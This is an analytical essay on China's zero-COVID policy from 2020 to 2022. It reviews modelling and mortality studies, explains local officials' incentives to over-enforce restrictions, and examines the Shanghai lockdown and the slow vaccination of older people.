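In a 2020 paper in *Science*, Chinazzi and colleagues estimated the effect of closing Wuhan, using a model that links more than 3,200 areas around the world by air and ground travel. They calibrated it to cases detected abroad, then ran it with and without the travel ban. They estimated that the ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only about three days, because infected travellers had already left Wuhan. The effect on other countries was larger, with the ban initially reducing the number of cases they imported from China by 77 percent. In the model, even a 90 percent cut in travel to and from China delayed the Chinese epidemic by no more than two weeks unless something else also reduced transmission.

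Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, used the dates when cities reported their first cases to track the spread of the virus. It reached 262 cities in 28 days, while the 2009 influenza pandemic took 132 days to reach as many. They estimated that the Wuhan travel ban delayed the virus's arrival in other cities by 2.91 days on average, which agrees well with Chinazzi's model. The 125 cities that imposed controls before finding a case averaged 13.0 cases in their first week, compared with 20.6 in the 171 cities that started later. Some of that gap may reflect luck, since cities that the virus reached late had more time to prepare.

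Tian and colleagues then fitted an epidemic model to the case reports and ran it under four scenarios, with these results for places outside Wuhan:

| Scenario | Confirmed cases by 19 February 2020 |
|---|---|
| No travel ban, no national measures | 744,000 |
| Travel ban only | 202,000 |
| National measures only | 199,000 |
| Both | 28,000 (actual count: 29,839) |

On these figures, neither policy alone would have reversed the epidemic by that date, and the two together reduced cases by 96 percent. The effect of the ban alone looks too large beside the other results. With infections doubling every 4.2 days, a three-day delay would mean about 40 percent fewer cases, not 73 percent. The ban also kept later travellers from starting new outbreaks, which could explain some of the difference. *Effect of Travel Restrictions of Wuhan City Against COVID-19*, another modelling study, estimates that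 closing the city three days later would have raised the risk of spread by about 40 percent.

The main evidence on the national measures is the *Nature* study by Lai and colleagues, cited above. They estimated that China would have had 67 times as many cases by the end of February without any restrictions, about five times as many without early detection and isolation, and 2.6 times as many without the reduction in contact between people. Travel restrictions between cities had the smallest effect. So sealing off Wuhan, the most famous part of the response, probably did less to stop the epidemic inside China than ordinary public health work on a very large scale.

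All of these studies have trouble separating the effects of measures that began in the same week. Tian and colleagues describe their results as associations, not proof of cause. The comparison with "no measures" also assumes that people would have carried on as usual, which is unlikely after Zhong's announcement. *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, also in *Science*, mentions masks, distancing and staying home when ill among the changes that probably slowed the virus after 23 January. People would have done some of this without orders, so the 67-fold figure is best read as an upper estimate of what the state's measures achieved. Voluntary caution alone, though, is very unlikely to have brought new cases to zero.

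### Deaths in early 2020

Death registers are a better check than case counts because they include people who were never tested. *Excess mortality in Wuhan city and other parts of China* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses registers covering more than 300 million people in 605 districts and counties. It compares the deaths recorded from January to March 2020 with the number expected from the trend of the previous five years.

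| Area | Observed deaths per 100,000, annual rate | Predicted | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, 3 districts | 1,147 | 735 | +56% (+33 to +87) |
| Rest of Hubei, 19 areas | 867 | 871 | 0% (−14 to +16) |
| Rest of China, 583 areas | 675 | 715 | −6% (−14 to +4) |

Outside Hubei, pneumonia deaths were 47 percent lower than predicted and road deaths were 23 percent lower. In Wuhan as a whole, 5,954 more people died than in the same months of 2019. Liu and colleagues attribute about 4,500 of these deaths to COVID-19. The official total was 3,869, after the city raised it by 1,290 in April.

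Most of these researchers worked for China CDC, which had an interest in the result. But they found more deaths than the government had announced and also reported harm from the lockdown. A hidden epidemic on Wuhan's scale in another province should have shown up in registers this large, unless officials altered those as well.

Huang cites a *Lancet* study of antibodies which suggests that nearly 760,000 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by April 2020, about 15 times the official count. With 4,500 deaths, that implies the virus killed roughly 0.6 percent of those it infected, far below the white paper's death rate of 5.6 percent among confirmed cases. Even at that rate, an epidemic that reached half of China's population, which had no immunity, would have killed about four million people.

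### Comparison with countries that let the virus spread

China's official count for 2020 was 96,972 cases and 4,791 deaths, according to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a review of evidence from four countries. Huang compares the totals with those of the United States in mid-May 2021:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | About 100,000 | More than 32 million |
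| Deaths | About 5,000 | Nearly 600,000 |
| Deaths per million people | Fewer than 4 | About 1,800 |

China certainly missed cases and some deaths, but the two rates would be equal only if it had missed more than 99 percent of its deaths. India, the only country of similar size, also had very large numbers of infections and deaths that spring.

*Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China*, a study of official statistics, cites a much higher estimate from 2023, of more than a million excess deaths a year in China from 2020 to 2022. That estimate used the 2015 to 2019 average as its baseline. China's population is ageing, so deaths rise from year to year even without an epidemic, and a flat baseline counts this rise as excess. The estimate is therefore poor evidence of a large hidden death toll in 2020 and 2021.

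China was also the only major economy to grow in 2020. Restrictions had kept workers away from factories in February, but ending the outbreak let most of the country reopen while others were still closing. Growth in 2021 is less informative, since Kewalramani notes that the target was easy to meet after such a weak year. Still, through 2021 there was little sign that China had lost more output by controlling the virus than other large countries had lost by living with it. Some smaller democracies, such as New Zealand, also kept infections very low.

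The public seems to have approved. Online surveys of urban residents by the University of California, San Diego, found that average trust in the central government rose from 8.23 out of 10 in June 2019 to 8.87 in May 2020. People in China may hesitate to criticise the government in a survey, but they had the same reason to hesitate in 2019.

### The costs in the first two years

The registers that show the lockdown's success also show that people died for lack of ordinary care. Of the additional deaths in Wuhan, 1,381 had causes other than pneumonia. Deaths from diabetes rose from 517 to 780. In the central districts, deaths from causes other than pneumonia fell inside hospitals and rose outside them, so Liu and colleagues think many patients could not reach a hospital or were afraid to go. Suicides in the city rose from 129 to 231. In the rest of Hubei, where COVID-19 killed few people but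 the lockdown was strict, suicides were 62 percent higher than predicted.

In Hangzhou, a sociologist, Li Jing, was almost unable to take her husband to hospital after he choked on a fish bone, because a neighbourhood rule allowed only one person per household to go out every other day. During Xinjiang's lockdown in summer 2020, residents said that critically ill people with other diseases could not get treatment, and authorities forced people to drink unproven herbal medicine. Yaqiu Wang of Human Rights Watch called some of the measures there "unnecessary, intrusive, inhumane, and not based on scientific evidence".

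Quarantine also applied to people who were not infected. Nada Sun, who was visiting family in Wenzhou, went to hospital with a tight chest in February 2020. She tested negative for the virus every time, but had to spend two weeks in quarantine and report her temperature and location twice a day to a chat group that included a local Party secretary. At a railway station in Yiwu, workers would not let passengers leave until they had requested a text message listing the provinces they had recently visited. South Korea and Taiwan used intrusive tracking too, but Huang argues they did so without seriously compromising democratic standards. In China, residents had few ways to challenge a decision or find out who held their data.

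The border closure shut out many Chinese citizens as well as foreigners, and it had to last as long as the virus circulated abroad and people at home had no immunity. China's success in containing the virus made that immunity harder to build. In a survey of six Chinese cities published by the business magazine Caixin in September 2020, fewer than a quarter of respondents thought that they or people close to them were at risk of infection. By the end of April 2021, China had given 17.4 vaccine doses per 100 people, compared with 71.1 in the United States. The pace then picked up sharply, but Zhang Wenhong, an infectious disease specialist in Shanghai, warned that the "most dangerous moment" for China would come when other countries had built up immunity and opened their borders.

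## Why local officials went further than Beijing asked

In April 2022 the central government required travellers arriving from abroad to spend 14 days in quarantine and another 7 under health monitoring. *Battle to Survive* (Guo and Grépin, 2024) points out that the north-eastern city of Shenyang required 28 days of each. Chinese speakers call it layer-by-layer escalation (层层加码, *cengceng jiama*) when each lower level of government makes an order stricter before passing it on.

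### How an order grew on its way down

In China, each level of government appoints the leaders of the level below, and a leader's record depends largely on what subordinates achieve. Leaders therefore set their subordinates higher targets than they must meet themselves. Guo and Grépin cite an older example from economic policy, in which the central government set a growth target of 7.5 percent a year for 2006 to 2010 and the provinces then set targets averaging 10.1 percent. These margins compound. If a province, a city, a county, a township and a neighbourhood committee each made an order 10 percent stricter, residents would face a rule 61 percent stricter than the original.

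Competition for promotion adds to the pressure. China has about 37,800 township heads but only 333 posts at the level of city mayor, and officials who lose their positions have few comparable jobs outside the state.

Beijing kept asking for both containment and growth. In March 2022 Xi called for the greatest possible control of the epidemic at the lowest possible cost. Kewalramani notes that local officials were formally free to adapt the rules to local conditions, but feared the consequences of an outbreak and put containment first.

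At the start of the pandemic, most local leaders were reluctant to impose lockdowns because their promotion depended on strong economic figures, according to *Career incentives of local leaders and crisis response* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The same ambition later made officials strict because their superiors' main priority had changed. The Diplomat (2022) argued that once zero-COVID became a mobilisation campaign, superiors judged local officials on containment alone.

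### Who was punished, and for what

Using state media and Party disciplinary notices, Bloomberg found in May 2022 that the authorities had punished more than 4,000 officials over some 51 local outbreaks, or about 80 per outbreak (cited in Kewalramani).

During the Delta outbreak of August 2021, the authorities punished more than 30 officials, from mayors down to the heads of hospitals and airports, Fortune (2021) reported. Yangzhou gave warnings to five people for mishandling mass testing. At least 74 officials lost their posts or received reprimands in the first Omicron wave of 2022, according to South China Morning Post's *Dozens of Chinese officials punished over latest wave of Covid-19 cases*.

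The punishments varied in severity, though. In one week of Tibet's outbreak later that year, the authorities disciplined 22 officials in Lhasa, firing five and giving the rest stern warnings, the South China Morning Post reported. Some officials were also punished for offences other than leniency. Bloomberg's *Beijing punishes officials over Covid-19 as Tianjin curbs tighten* (2022) describes a dozen cases in Beijing, eight of them for lying about their movements.

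Officials were punished much less often for going too far. Hao Jianjun, the mayor of Dandong, had to apologise for harsh lockdown measures after residents protested, but he was not punished (The Diplomat, 2022). Li Qiang, Shanghai's Party secretary, joined the Politburo Standing Committee in October 2022 despite public anger (The Diplomat, 2022). Li's case is weaker evidence because he was a long-standing ally of Xi and might have risen anyway.

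### A worked example

Suppose an official learns of a few cases and must decide whether to lock down a city. Let p be the chance that the outbreak escapes control without a lockdown, P the personal penalty if it does, and c the part of the lockdown's harm that falls on the official, such as complaints or a worse growth figure. An official who thinks only of his career locks down when p × P is greater than c.

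If p = 0.02, P = 100 and c = 1, the expected penalty is 2. This is more than c, so the official locks down. These numbers, like all the others in the example, are invented.

Suppose the lockdown does 1,000 units of harm to the city as a whole, and an escaped outbreak would do 10,000. If the chance of escape is 2 percent, the lockdown does 1,000 units of harm to prevent an expected 200. The city would gain from a lockdown only if the chance of escape were above 10 percent, but the official orders one whenever the chance is above 1 percent.

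| Chance of escape | Official's expected penalty (lockdown costs the official 1) | City's expected loss (lockdown costs the city 1,000) | Official's choice | Better choice for the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 50 | Stay open | Stay open |
| 2% | 2 | 200 | Lock down | Stay open |
| 15% | 15 | 1,500 | Lock down | Lock down |

The example simplifies by assuming that lockdowns always work and that officials care only about themselves. Many surely feared deaths as well, and Mankikar (2022), in *The Xi Plan*, thinks that lower officials wanted to be seen carrying out Xi's signature policy in full. Officials who sincerely tried to prevent the worst case would often make the same choices as those who were merely frightened for themselves, so it is hard to infer their motives from their decisions.

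*The impact of accountability on local officials' behavior* (Zeng and Yi, 2022) builds a similar formal model. Officials who are passive see more cases, and their chance of punishment rises in proportion to the number of cases. Active officials get no extra reward, because the centre regards protecting the public as a basic duty. Officials who have risen quickly lose most from punishment, since they have the best prospects. Officials in the model always act, because the gain from acting is the product of four positive numbers: the added chance of punishment per case, the extra cases that passivity allows, the size of the penalty and the official's speed of promotion. But the model leaves out the harm a lockdown does, so it cannot show when an official ought to stop.

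### What the data show about careers and strictness

Zeng and Yi tested their model on 237 cities from January to early May 2020. Places whose mayors and provincial governors had been promoted faster had fewer confirmed cases. They recommend strict accountability, especially for other centralised countries. The result is hard to interpret because they also treat speed of promotion as a sign of ability. Fast-rising mayors may have controlled the virus better because they were more competent rather than because they had more to lose.

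Gong, Yan and Zhao (2023), in *Crisis Control in Top-down Bureaucracy*, used age instead. By convention, a city's Party secretary has little chance of promotion from the age of 58, so those aged 54 to 57 are near their last opportunity. A later version of the study, in Yan (2024), *Three Essays on Applied Microeconomics and Political Economy*, covers 274 cities from April 2021 to December 2022. For each additional daily case, averaged over a week, the probability of restrictions rose by 0.73 percentage points more under secretaries aged 54 to 57 than under others, a gap of about seven points at ten cases a day. The difference was clear only in outbreaks of more than 50 cases, and it was smaller in richer and more urban places, where a shutdown would do more economic damage.

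Yan concludes that the findings do not support the idea that ambition led officials into "reckless actions". They suggest that ambitious officials still took the economy into account. But the data show how readily leaders imposed restrictions, not whether the restrictions did more good than harm, so they cannot rule out that the restrictions were excessive. The comparison also misses any pressure that affected all officials equally, such as the risk of losing their jobs, which even a 59-year-old with no hope of promotion faced.

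Guo and Grépin studied that second motive. They collected 131 reports in the main central state media of officials punished over COVID-19 between May 2020 and September 2022. They grouped the reports into eight waves and compared the timing with a 0-to-100 index of each province's restrictions. When the wave of late December 2020 began, provinces where nobody had yet been punished tightened their restrictions by an average of 3.2 points. They also cut economic support by 7.3 points on a similar scale. Officials seem to have noticed that none of the reported punishments was for failing to help people financially.

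The pattern is less regular than the paper's summary implies. Restrictions in these provinces jumped at the start of only three of the eight waves. In the provinces where the punishments took place, restrictions rose after 29 of 56 instances, or about half. Waves of punishment also tended to coincide with waves of infection. Guo and Grépin adjusted for case numbers and found similar results after leaving out provinces with new outbreaks, but a province with no cases may still tighten its rules because the virus is spreading nearby. The study is decent evidence that officials watched what happened to their colleagues, but weaker evidence of how much this changed their policies.

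### Patients, buses, health codes and roads

The Diplomat reported that during Xi'an's lockdown, a man with acute angina died after a hospital refused to treat him because of its lockdown instructions. By then hospital staff had the same incentive as city leaders. If they admitted an infected patient, their superiors could trace the outbreak to them, but a death from heart disease would not appear in the COVID-19 figures. On 1 November 2022, a three-year-old in Lanzhou, which was also under lockdown, died after failing to get medical care.

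In September 2022 a bus taking people from Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, to a quarantine centre overturned in an accident that killed nearly 30 of them. Mankikar notes that the officials who decided to move the passengers had arranged the journey for the middle of the night, which led to public speculation about their motives.

Some local governments blocked expressways, ports, docks, railway stations and airports without permission. These closures may be the clearest case of officials bearing little of the harm their decisions caused. A county that closes a road keeps out drivers who might be infected, while much of the loss falls on factories and shops elsewhere.

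In the best-known abuse of health codes, local officials used them to prevent a protest, not out of excessive caution about infection. In June 2022 customers of several rural banks in Henan, who could not withdraw their savings, tried to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. Their codes turned red, which stopped them from moving around, although they had not been near an outbreak. Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities later punished five people and announced that officials had given red codes to more than 1,300 depositors.

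### Why orders against excess failed

The central government knew about these problems and repeatedly told local officials to stop. In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, called on local governments to avoid arbitrary lockdowns and objected to unauthorised closures of restaurants, supermarkets and tourist sites. In April the State Council warned local governments not to block transport routes without authorisation. A month later, Kewalramani reports, the State Council was still promising to lift restrictions on lorries from low-risk areas, which suggests the April order had not worked.

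The worked example helps explain why. Under an order against excess, an official who locks down needlessly has a chance q of a penalty E, so his expected loss from locking down rises to c + q × E. If E is 100, as severe as the penalty for an outbreak, and q is 0.5 percent, that loss is 1.5. This is still less than the expected penalty of 2 for staying open, so he locks down anyway. To make him wait until the risk reached 10 percent, as the city's interest requires, Beijing would have to punish 9 percent of needless lockdowns as harshly as it punishes outbreaks.

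Beijing did not regularly punish officials for going too far. The South China Morning Post's *Why China’s local officials will remain caught in zero-Covid ‘paradox’* describes how Beijing publicly named cities for excessive measures while it punished others for doing too little. Jin Dongyan, a virologist at the University of Hong Kong, said in the article that officials could lose their posts either way. The Zhengzhou case shows that this was possible, but the known punishments were overwhelmingly for outbreaks.

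It was also harder to prove that an official had done too much than too little. An outbreak showed up in case counts within days, and everyone knew whose district it was in. The harm from a lockdown was spread across many households and businesses, and an official could always say that the outbreak would have been worse without it. The Diplomat argues that complaints from residents, which might have exposed this harm, counted for less in officials' evaluations under zero-COVID.

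Signals from the top were mixed. In May 2022 Xi called for a fight against any attempt to question the policy, while Premier Li Keqiang urged officials to revive the economy. In July the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, told them that balancing epidemic control, normal life and the economy was not an "either-or" question, but a county leader deciding whether to close a motorway over three cases often had to choose. Officials could not tell from any of this how large an outbreak they could have without losing their jobs, which was what a lenient official most needed to know.

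Guo and Grépin suggest that superiors should also have held officials to account for unnecessary measures and poor economic support. That would have made the incentives less lopsided, but they also cite a review of 340 COVID-19 disciplinary cases, which found that too much emphasis on punishment may have led officials to evade responsibility or pass it to others.

On 29 November 2022, after protests against the restrictions, the Party-run *Zhejiang Daily* blamed local officials for misinterpreting zero-COVID. Mankikar points out that this contradicted the *People's Daily*, which had said days earlier that the Party and Xi determined how to carry out the policy. Local officials did make many of the worst decisions, but under a system of penalties that their superiors had designed and kept in place for almost three years.

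### Shanghai's lighter methods

Local officials also used their discretion to impose milder controls. The best example is Shanghai, which Dali Yang describes in a chapter of the *Party Watch Annual Report 2022*, edited by Molly Henry. Until early March 2022, the city relied on what it called precision prevention and control. Its disease control centre traced contacts and closed particular sites, without the population-wide testing that many other cities used. Officials elsewhere regarded it as a model.

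So the system did not force every official to be as strict as possible. But Shanghai had advantages that a county in Guizhou lacked. It was the country's richest city, with strong public health experts, and its leaders could argue that closing it would damage the whole economy. Yang also thinks Xi had very likely approved the experiment. In the example's terms, Li Qiang faced a higher c than most officials and probably a lower P.

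Shanghai's lighter method also depended on its neighbours' willingness to tolerate it. In March, dozens of cities in Jiangsu and Zhejiang found Omicron cases that had come from Shanghai. The two provinces reported them to the national authorities, which put pressure on the city, and nearby cities tightened their own controls until trade with Shanghai suffered. When a city accepted more risk, its neighbours had to live with some of it, and their officials would answer for any local outbreaks.

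The national leadership decided to lock Shanghai down at the end of March, so local officials were not exceeding their orders when they imposed the city's strictest pandemic measure. As late as 26 March, Wu Fan, a public health expert who had spoken for the lighter approach, told reporters that Shanghai was too important to close. She later had to make an internal self-criticism for saying so, according to a source of Yang's with knowledge of the city's health policy.

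## Why the policy stayed in place after Omicron

Shanghai's targeted methods had contained earlier variants with little disruption, but they failed against Omicron within a month, and the city then spent two months in lockdown. China still kept zero-COVID until December 2022. Its leaders had a sound medical reason not to open the country in March 2022, when tens of millions of older people were not fully vaccinated. But the government did little to close that gap, so the medical reason explains less with each month that followed.

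### A smaller margin for error

As in Wuhan, control measures had to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of transmission to stop an outbreak. That share rises from 67 percent when R is 3 to 89 percent when R is 9.

Officials can contain an outbreak while missing almost one infection in three when R is 3, but only one in nine when R is 9. If a city starts with ten cases and its testing, tracing and closures prevent 80 percent of transmission, an R of 3 means that each case leads to 0.6 new ones, and the fifth round of infection has less than one new case on average. With an R of 9, each case leads to 1.8, and the fifth round has about 190.

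These round numbers are close to the published estimates. *The reproduction rate of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 different variants* cites an average reproduction number of 3.28 for the original strain, from 12 early studies. For Omicron, *The effective reproductive number of the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2* (Liu and Rocklöv, 2022) gives an average of 9.5 in its text and 8.2 in its abstract, from estimates that differ widely. *Age-specific transmission dynamics under suppression control measures during SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 epidemic*, a study of the Shanghai outbreak, gives 7.9. The share of transmission that controls had to prevent therefore rose from about 70 percent to between 87 and 89 percent.

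Shanghai already had some protection in early March from masks, routine precautions and vaccines. The same study estimates that each case was still infecting 3.6 others on 4 March, so the city's additional measures had to prevent about 72 percent of the remaining transmission to bring that number down to one. Vaccines had reduced transmission only slightly. *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2022) estimates that each case that week infected 3.4 others with vaccination and would have infected 3.9 without it.

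Omicron also left less time to react. In the model that Cai and colleagues used, a newly infected person starts to infect others after 1.2 days on average, so a tracer who needs two days to find a contact will often be too late. Most cases were hard to notice. According to *Estimation of disease burden and clinical severity of COVID-19*, Shanghai had reported 626,811 infections by 1 June and classed 91 percent of them as asymptomatic. *The Effect of Strict Lockdown on Omicron SARS-CoV-2 Variant Transmission in Shanghai* attributes the high share partly to vaccination and to mass testing, which finds people early. Because fever clinics could not find people who had no fever, officials had to test everyone repeatedly.

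In *Assessing the feasibility of sustaining SARS-CoV-2 local containment in China*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) simulated what it would take to stop Omicron in a large Chinese city. They started each outbreak with three infected people, assumed high vaccination but no boosters, and ran each set of controls 100 times. They counted an outbreak as contained if the average number of people each case infected fell below one. BA.1 and BA.2 are the first two main forms of Omicron, and BA.2 caused the Shanghai outbreak.

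| Controls | BA.1 contained | BA.2 contained |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing, local lockdowns and one round of local testing, with stricter symptom checks, masks and screening of exposed workers | 3% | 0% |
| The same, with five rounds of testing across the whole district | 34% | 4% |
| The same, with much tighter limits on movement | 85% | 83% |

Zero-COVID was therefore still possible, but only with restrictions that China had previously reserved for its worst outbreaks. The policy also had to contain the virus every time it came back. If each outbreak had an independent 83 percent chance of containment, the chance of containing ten in a row would be about 16 percent. In practice, when containment failed, officials responded with a longer lockdown.

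### Shanghai, March to June 2022

Dali Yang's chapter in Henry shows how hard Shanghai tried to avoid a lockdown. By 18 March the city had traced 17,875 close contacts and 49,140 contacts of those contacts. Over two days that week, health workers took more than 14 million samples from seven million people. Daily infections still rose into the thousands. On 23 March the police announced that they were investigating two people for writing online that the city would lock down.

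Four days later the city announced that the districts east of the Huangpu River would close for four days from 28 March, and the rest of the city for four days from 1 April. The eastern side did not reopen on time. On 30 March Li Qiang put the whole city under what he called "static management", and on 2 April Vice Premier Sun Chunlan arrived to supervise the campaign on behalf of the national leadership. By the end of April more than 15 million residents were gradually being allowed outside, but about nine million were still under closed management, according to Global Times. The citywide lockdown ended on 1 June.

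Officials had promised that food would remain plentiful and affordable. But residents had heard for weeks that there would be no lockdown, and many had not stocked up even for the few days first announced. Deliveries broke down. The government organised supplies through approved companies and group purchases, but these attracted profiteers and often delivered poor-quality food. According to leaked minutes of a meeting of infectious disease experts on 8 April, most families might not starve but had little left to eat. Neighbours bartered and placed bulk orders together. Yang reports that doctors used medical euphemisms to record some cases of severe and even fatal malnutrition.

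A sick resident needed permission to leave home, then transport, then a hospital willing to admit them, and many hospital staff were out taking swabs. Volunteers compiled a list of more than 200 people who had died at least partly because they could not get medical care. The list is not a systematic count, so the real number could be much larger. The official number of COVID-19 deaths by 1 June was 588, which is probably also too low. The virus had hit nursing homes in March, and the authorities attributed few of the deaths there to COVID-19.

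Quarantine caused the most fear. Three Shanghai experts, including Zhang Wenhong, wanted to let some infected people isolate at home. Sun instead insisted on quarantine for everyone who tested positive, their close contacts and the contacts of those contacts. There were not enough places, conditions were often bad, and officials separated children from their parents. Uninfected people feared catching the virus there. In May officials began to remove all of a building's residents and spray disinfectant through their homes if a single resident tested positive. Some residents responded by helping neighbours who had tested positive at home to avoid the official test.

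The lockdown ended the outbreak. New infections peaked on 13 April, and by 18 April each case was infecting fewer than one other person on average. But Kewalramani reports that Shanghai's economic output in the second quarter was 13.7 percent lower than a year earlier, and that urban unemployment reached 12.5 percent. An uncontrolled outbreak would also have kept people from work, so the lockdown may not have caused the whole loss.

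Shanghai was one of many places under restrictions that spring. Mark and Schuman (2022), in *China's Faltering "Zero COVID" Policy*, list lockdowns from Hainan in the south to Jilin in the north-east, and note that the policy particularly hurt restaurants, tourism and other services, which employ the largest share of China's workers. The government had set a growth target of about 5.5 percent for 2022. In May the State Council announced 33 measures to support the economy, and by June Xi was asking officials only for "relatively good" economic results. After Wuhan, a hard lockdown had allowed most of the country to work normally for months. Omicron made that trade-off much worse, because lockdowns were wider and the next outbreak was likely to come sooner.

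### An order against doubt and a looser zero

On 5 May, with Shanghai in its sixth week of lockdown, the Politburo Standing Committee promised victory. According to Xinhua's *China will surely win anti-COVID war in Shanghai* (2022), the committee called for "resolutely fighting any attempts to distort, question or dismiss" the policy and said that relaxing controls would undoubtedly cause massive numbers of infections and deaths. In the longer Chinese text, it told officials to overcome "contempt, indifference and self-righteousness". Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, suggested that the warning was aimed at senior officials who were wavering. That is plausible, since the leadership would probably not have issued such a warning if everyone agreed.

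Shanghai responded with a mobilisation meeting the next day, and neighbourhood leaders signed "military orders" that committed them to targets for the number of positive cases.

Meanwhile, officials were making the goal easier to reach. On 1 May, a Shanghai official said that a district had "basically" stopped community transmission if its new daily infections stayed below one per 100,000 residents for three days. A district of a million people could have nine new cases a day and still qualify. A district with no new cases for three days had reached zero. Shine, a Shanghai news site, reported that the city had updated its standard after reviewing its campaign and consulting experts. Cases inside quarantine zones did not count, and on this basis Shanghai reached zero on 17 May. In 2020, Hubei had waited for about two weeks without any reported cases.

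Kewalramani considers this a critical shift, because "zero" no longer meant zero infections, but the change was more gradual. Other locked-down cities usually started to reopen after three days without a case in the community, according to Inquirer's *Shanghai achieves ‘zero COVID’ status but normal life is weeks away* (2022). A Xinhua article of 28 March, reprinted by Hunan Daily (2022), had already said that dynamic clearing was meant to hold the "bottom line" (底线) of preventing a large-scale resurgence, not to reach zero infections.

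The new standard probably gave officials another reason to send people to quarantine quickly, because cases found there did not count against their district. Leaders also still defined the bottom line in terms of infections. If they had defined it as preventing mass deaths or the collapse of hospitals, vaccinating older people would have been the most direct way to achieve that.

### The medical case for waiting

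China's leaders had just seen Hong Kong fail to contain Omicron. In early March 2022 the city of about 7.5 million people was reporting more than 60,000 cases a day and had the highest COVID-19 death rate in the world, mainly because few of its oldest residents were vaccinated. Omicron was milder than Delta for most people, and doctors in Shanghai mostly saw mild cases. But Liang Wannian, who led the National Health Commission's expert group, warned in April that the variant killed more than 10 percent of infected people aged 80 or over.

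Mainland China had the same weakness on a larger scale. As of 17 March, about 52 million people aged 60 or over were not fully vaccinated. Among people over 80, only 50.7 percent had received their first course of vaccine and 19.7 percent a booster, according to Wang and colleagues. Very few people had immunity from earlier infection. Mark and Schuman put intensive-care capacity at 4.4 beds per 100,000 people, compared with 25.8 in the United States and 33.9 in Germany.

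Cai and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, calculated what might happen if China opened in these conditions. They divided the population into 14 age groups and moved people between stages of infection, illness, treatment and recovery. The main scenario rested on these assumptions:

- Twenty infected people enter the country on 1 March 2022, and the epidemic runs for six months.
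- Each case would infect 3.9 others without vaccination, or 3.4 with it. There are no strict restrictions and no antiviral drugs.
- Health workers give five million boosters a day, until 90 percent of those eligible have had one.
- Omicron is as severe for unvaccinated people of each age as it was in Hong Kong.
- The death rate among patients does not rise when hospitals are full.

The projected result was 112 million people with symptoms, 2.7 million admissions to intensive care and about 1.55 million deaths. At the peak, one million patients would need intensive care, 15.6 times the number of beds. Unvaccinated people aged 60 or over would account for about three-quarters of the deaths.

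Some of these assumptions make the forecast too low. Overwhelmed hospitals would surely lose more patients, and when the team assumed that vaccines worked less well against Omicron, forecast deaths rose by 50 percent. But frightened people would probably have stayed at home without orders, which would have slowed the epidemic. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, applying Hong Kong's death rates by age and vaccination status to the mainland population. They estimated between 0.73 and 1.08 million deaths if 60 percent of people caught the virus. Still, the Fudan figure was a reasonable warning, and later estimates of the deaths that followed the actual opening are of the same order of magnitude. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives 1.41 million, and *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*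 gives 1.87 million.

Defenders of zero-COVID could cite 1.55 million deaths as a reason never to relax. But most of the Fudan study was about how to relax more safely. The team changed one condition at a time, with these effects:

| Change to the main scenario | Reduction in deaths | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate the remaining 52 million people aged 60 or over | 61% | About 610,000 |
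| Treat half of symptomatic patients with a drug that is 80% effective | 40% | About 930,000 |
| Treat all symptomatic patients with a drug that is 89% effective | 89% | About 170,000 |
| Impose restrictions strict enough to reduce R to 2 | 49% | About 800,000 |

The last figure is too favourable, because a slower epidemic would continue beyond the six months of the simulation. No single change brought deaths down to the 88,000 that influenza causes in China in a normal year. But in the model, if 97 percent of older people were vaccinated and at least half of symptomatic patients took antivirals, deaths might be comparable to those from influenza and there might be enough intensive-care beds.

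### What the government did with the time

On these figures, a delay long enough to vaccinate older people could have saved more than 900,000 lives, which would justify a good deal of economic loss. But a delay in which nothing changes only postpones the deaths, while the harm from the restrictions accumulates. It can even lead to more deaths, because vaccine protection fades. The Fudan model assumes this happens about six months after the last dose.

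A vaccination drive could have been quick. At five million doses a day, giving two doses to each of the 52 million would have taken three weeks. Reaching frail or reluctant people would have been slower, but China's health system had already given more than three billion doses. Yet the share of older people who were fully vaccinated rose only from about 80 percent in March to 84.5 percent in late July, leaving roughly 40 million without a full course four months after Hong Kong's outbreak had shown the danger they faced. By late June, only about 60 percent of people aged 60 or over had received a booster.

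The low coverage began with an early decision to give healthy adults priority. That made some sense while the aim was to stop transmission, since working-age people have more contacts. It made much less sense after Omicron appeared, because vaccines did little to stop it from spreading but could still prevent deaths.

China also chose not to use foreign mRNA vaccines. Mark and Schuman noted in April 2022 that Beijing was waiting for a Chinese version, although tests had shown that China's two main vaccines, which used inactivated virus, gave limited protection against new variants. China had approved an imported antiviral, nirmatrelvir-ritonavir, so it was not refusing all foreign medicine.

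The choice of vaccine probably mattered less than who received it. In Hong Kong, people with three doses had the lowest death rates, whether they had taken the Chinese vaccine CoronaVac or the mRNA vaccine Comirnaty. Wang and colleagues estimated that the unvaccinated, about 10 percent of the mainland population, would account for more than 70 percent of deaths. Importing mRNA vaccines might still have helped, especially for people who received fewer than three doses, but the 52 million could have had a useful Chinese-made vaccine at any time.

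Meanwhile, staff and money went into finding and isolating cases. Cities set up testing booths in large numbers. By 23 March, Jilin province had built 13 makeshift hospitals with 22,973 beds and was building four more, and the government wanted every province to have at least two or three ready to open within two days. These hospitals isolated people with mild cases but did not add intensive care capacity. More than 37,000 medical workers came to Shanghai from other provinces and the army, many of them to help with testing.

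Australia, New Zealand and Singapore made better use of the time they spent containing the virus than China did. They vaccinated most of their people before opening up, and Wang and colleagues note that they had remarkably few deaths despite large numbers of infections. China's leaders were right that opening in March 2022 would have been dangerous, but they argued publicly as if immediate relaxation were the only alternative to zero-COVID.

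### Xi's stake, the Party Congress and the experts

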